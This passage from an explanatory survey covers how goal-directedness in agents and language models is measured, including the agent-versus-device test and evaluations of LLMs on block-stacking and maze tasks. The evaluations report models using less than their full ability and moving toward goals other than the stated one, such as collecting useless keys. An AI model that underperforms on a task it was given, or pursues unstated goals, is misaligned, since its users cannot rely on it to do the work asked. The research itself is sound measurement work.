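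The result also depends on what the utility function may refer to. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any agent that never randomises gets the maximum score if the utility function can reward the agent's own actions. They therefore consider scoring a language model on the text it produces uninformative. Restricting the utility function to outcomes avoids this, but the analyst can then miss the outcome the agent is pursuing and report a misleadingly low score. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on the analyst's choice of causal variables.

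### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already used prediction to decide whether a system has goals, but with a different model of errors. It compares a goal-seeking agent with a device instead of with random choice. A device responds to its inputs by a fixed table, perhaps with some noise. The paper gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the system moves.

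Their agent chooses one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. They average over all values of ε and over the possible goals. This model needs no β and has no problem of units, because it depends only on which actions are best. It fits the daydreaming commuter exactly, but doesn't account for how bad each mistake is.

They tested the method on a triangle moving in a grid, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. When modelled as a device, the triangle could respond only to the square in front of it and its last move.

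- When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device.
- When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent.
- When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, the odds were about 98,000 to 1 that it was an agent.
- When it moved at random for 100 steps, the probability that it was a device was 92%, although neither hypothesis predicted it well.

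The detour gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route, partly because it includes more decisions. The goal-directedness score likewise grows with the number of decisions.

Orseau and colleagues also had the triangle change its target partway. An agent model with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than the device model did. A model that allowed occasional goal changes predicted it far better than either.

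Comparing the agent and device hypotheses can distinguish the two drivers who are both right 70% of the time, even when the goal is known. Suppose we watch each driver for ten days, and a device may have a different habit at each of the ten junctions. If the first driver is right seven times out of ten at every junction, the odds are about 5,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. For the second driver, who makes the same three mistakes every day, the odds are about 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of a device. This result correctly reflects that the mistakes aren't random, but a person with a bad map could make them while still trying to reach a destination. The agent hypothesis fits the second driver badly because it assumes that the driver knows which turn is better.

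### Objections to measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of their examples is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every path is equally good, so they say wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. In another, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. These cases seem to do little to undermine the score. If every action gives the same utility, every softmax policy is uniform, so the score is zero for all behaviour. That is the right result in both cases, because a score of zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

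Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how precisely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it might want to stop another mouse from getting the cheese. The analyst can use the score to compare these possibilities only if they list them and observe situations in which they lead to different choices. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice whose best moves depend on each other's. The analyst then needs a model of how each mouse predicts the other, and calculating the score may become intractable.

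They conclude that a measurement describes the relation between a system and the analyst's model, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that finding no evidence of goals doesn't establish that a system has none.

### Measurements on language models

Researchers have measured goal-directedness in language models, but mostly with scores other than the Boltzmann coefficient. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) score a policy by how much more likely it is to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from choosing actions at random. They also compare ordinary rewards with sparse ones, which reward only a few states and so favour planning ahead. As a rough analogue, they trained some copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an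 early open model, on every word of each answer and others on only a few words. A classifier could usually identify how a copy had been trained from its internal activity, but this falls well short of showing that the sparsely trained copies were more goal-directed.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MacDermott and colleagues' score, mix goal-directedness with ability. They define goal-directedness as

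(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change this ratio. An agent that does worse than random gets a negative score, and an agent with limited ability can still score 1 by making full use of that ability.

To estimate a model's full ability, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it chose blocks using estimates with errors of that size.

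Of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in early 2025, most scored below 1 on some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to try hard helped, but not enough to eliminate the shortfall.

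The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so this score looks more stable than the fitted coefficients for language models in games. But all four tasks involved stacking blocks, and the method assumes that models make full use of their abilities on the smaller tasks. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may take fewer measurements because it is pursuing that goal too.

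In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency to move towards something other than the stated goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through text mazes and compared its moves with the optimal ones. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from games that keys are worth collecting. A utility function that rewarded keys would predict these moves better, but the better fit would not establish whether the moves reflected a preference for keys or a mistaken belief that the key was useful.

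They also looked for false beliefs inside the model. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the maze as the model represented it, using the model's internal activity from before it began to reason. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one, so the model may have chosen those moves well given a mistaken belief about the maze. The 58% probably overestimates how often this happens, because a maze often has more than one optimal move, so some matches will occur by chance. The reconstruction was also only about 70% accurate, and changing the model's internal activity at a single layer did not reliably change its moves.

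*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies the test of prediction to beliefs. It considers a model that has to act without knowing which of two possible states the world is in. If the model acts on a belief, a single number for that belief should be enough to predict its answers to different questions reasonably well. An analyst who could estimate beliefs this way would not have to explain every consistent mistake by changing the utility function.
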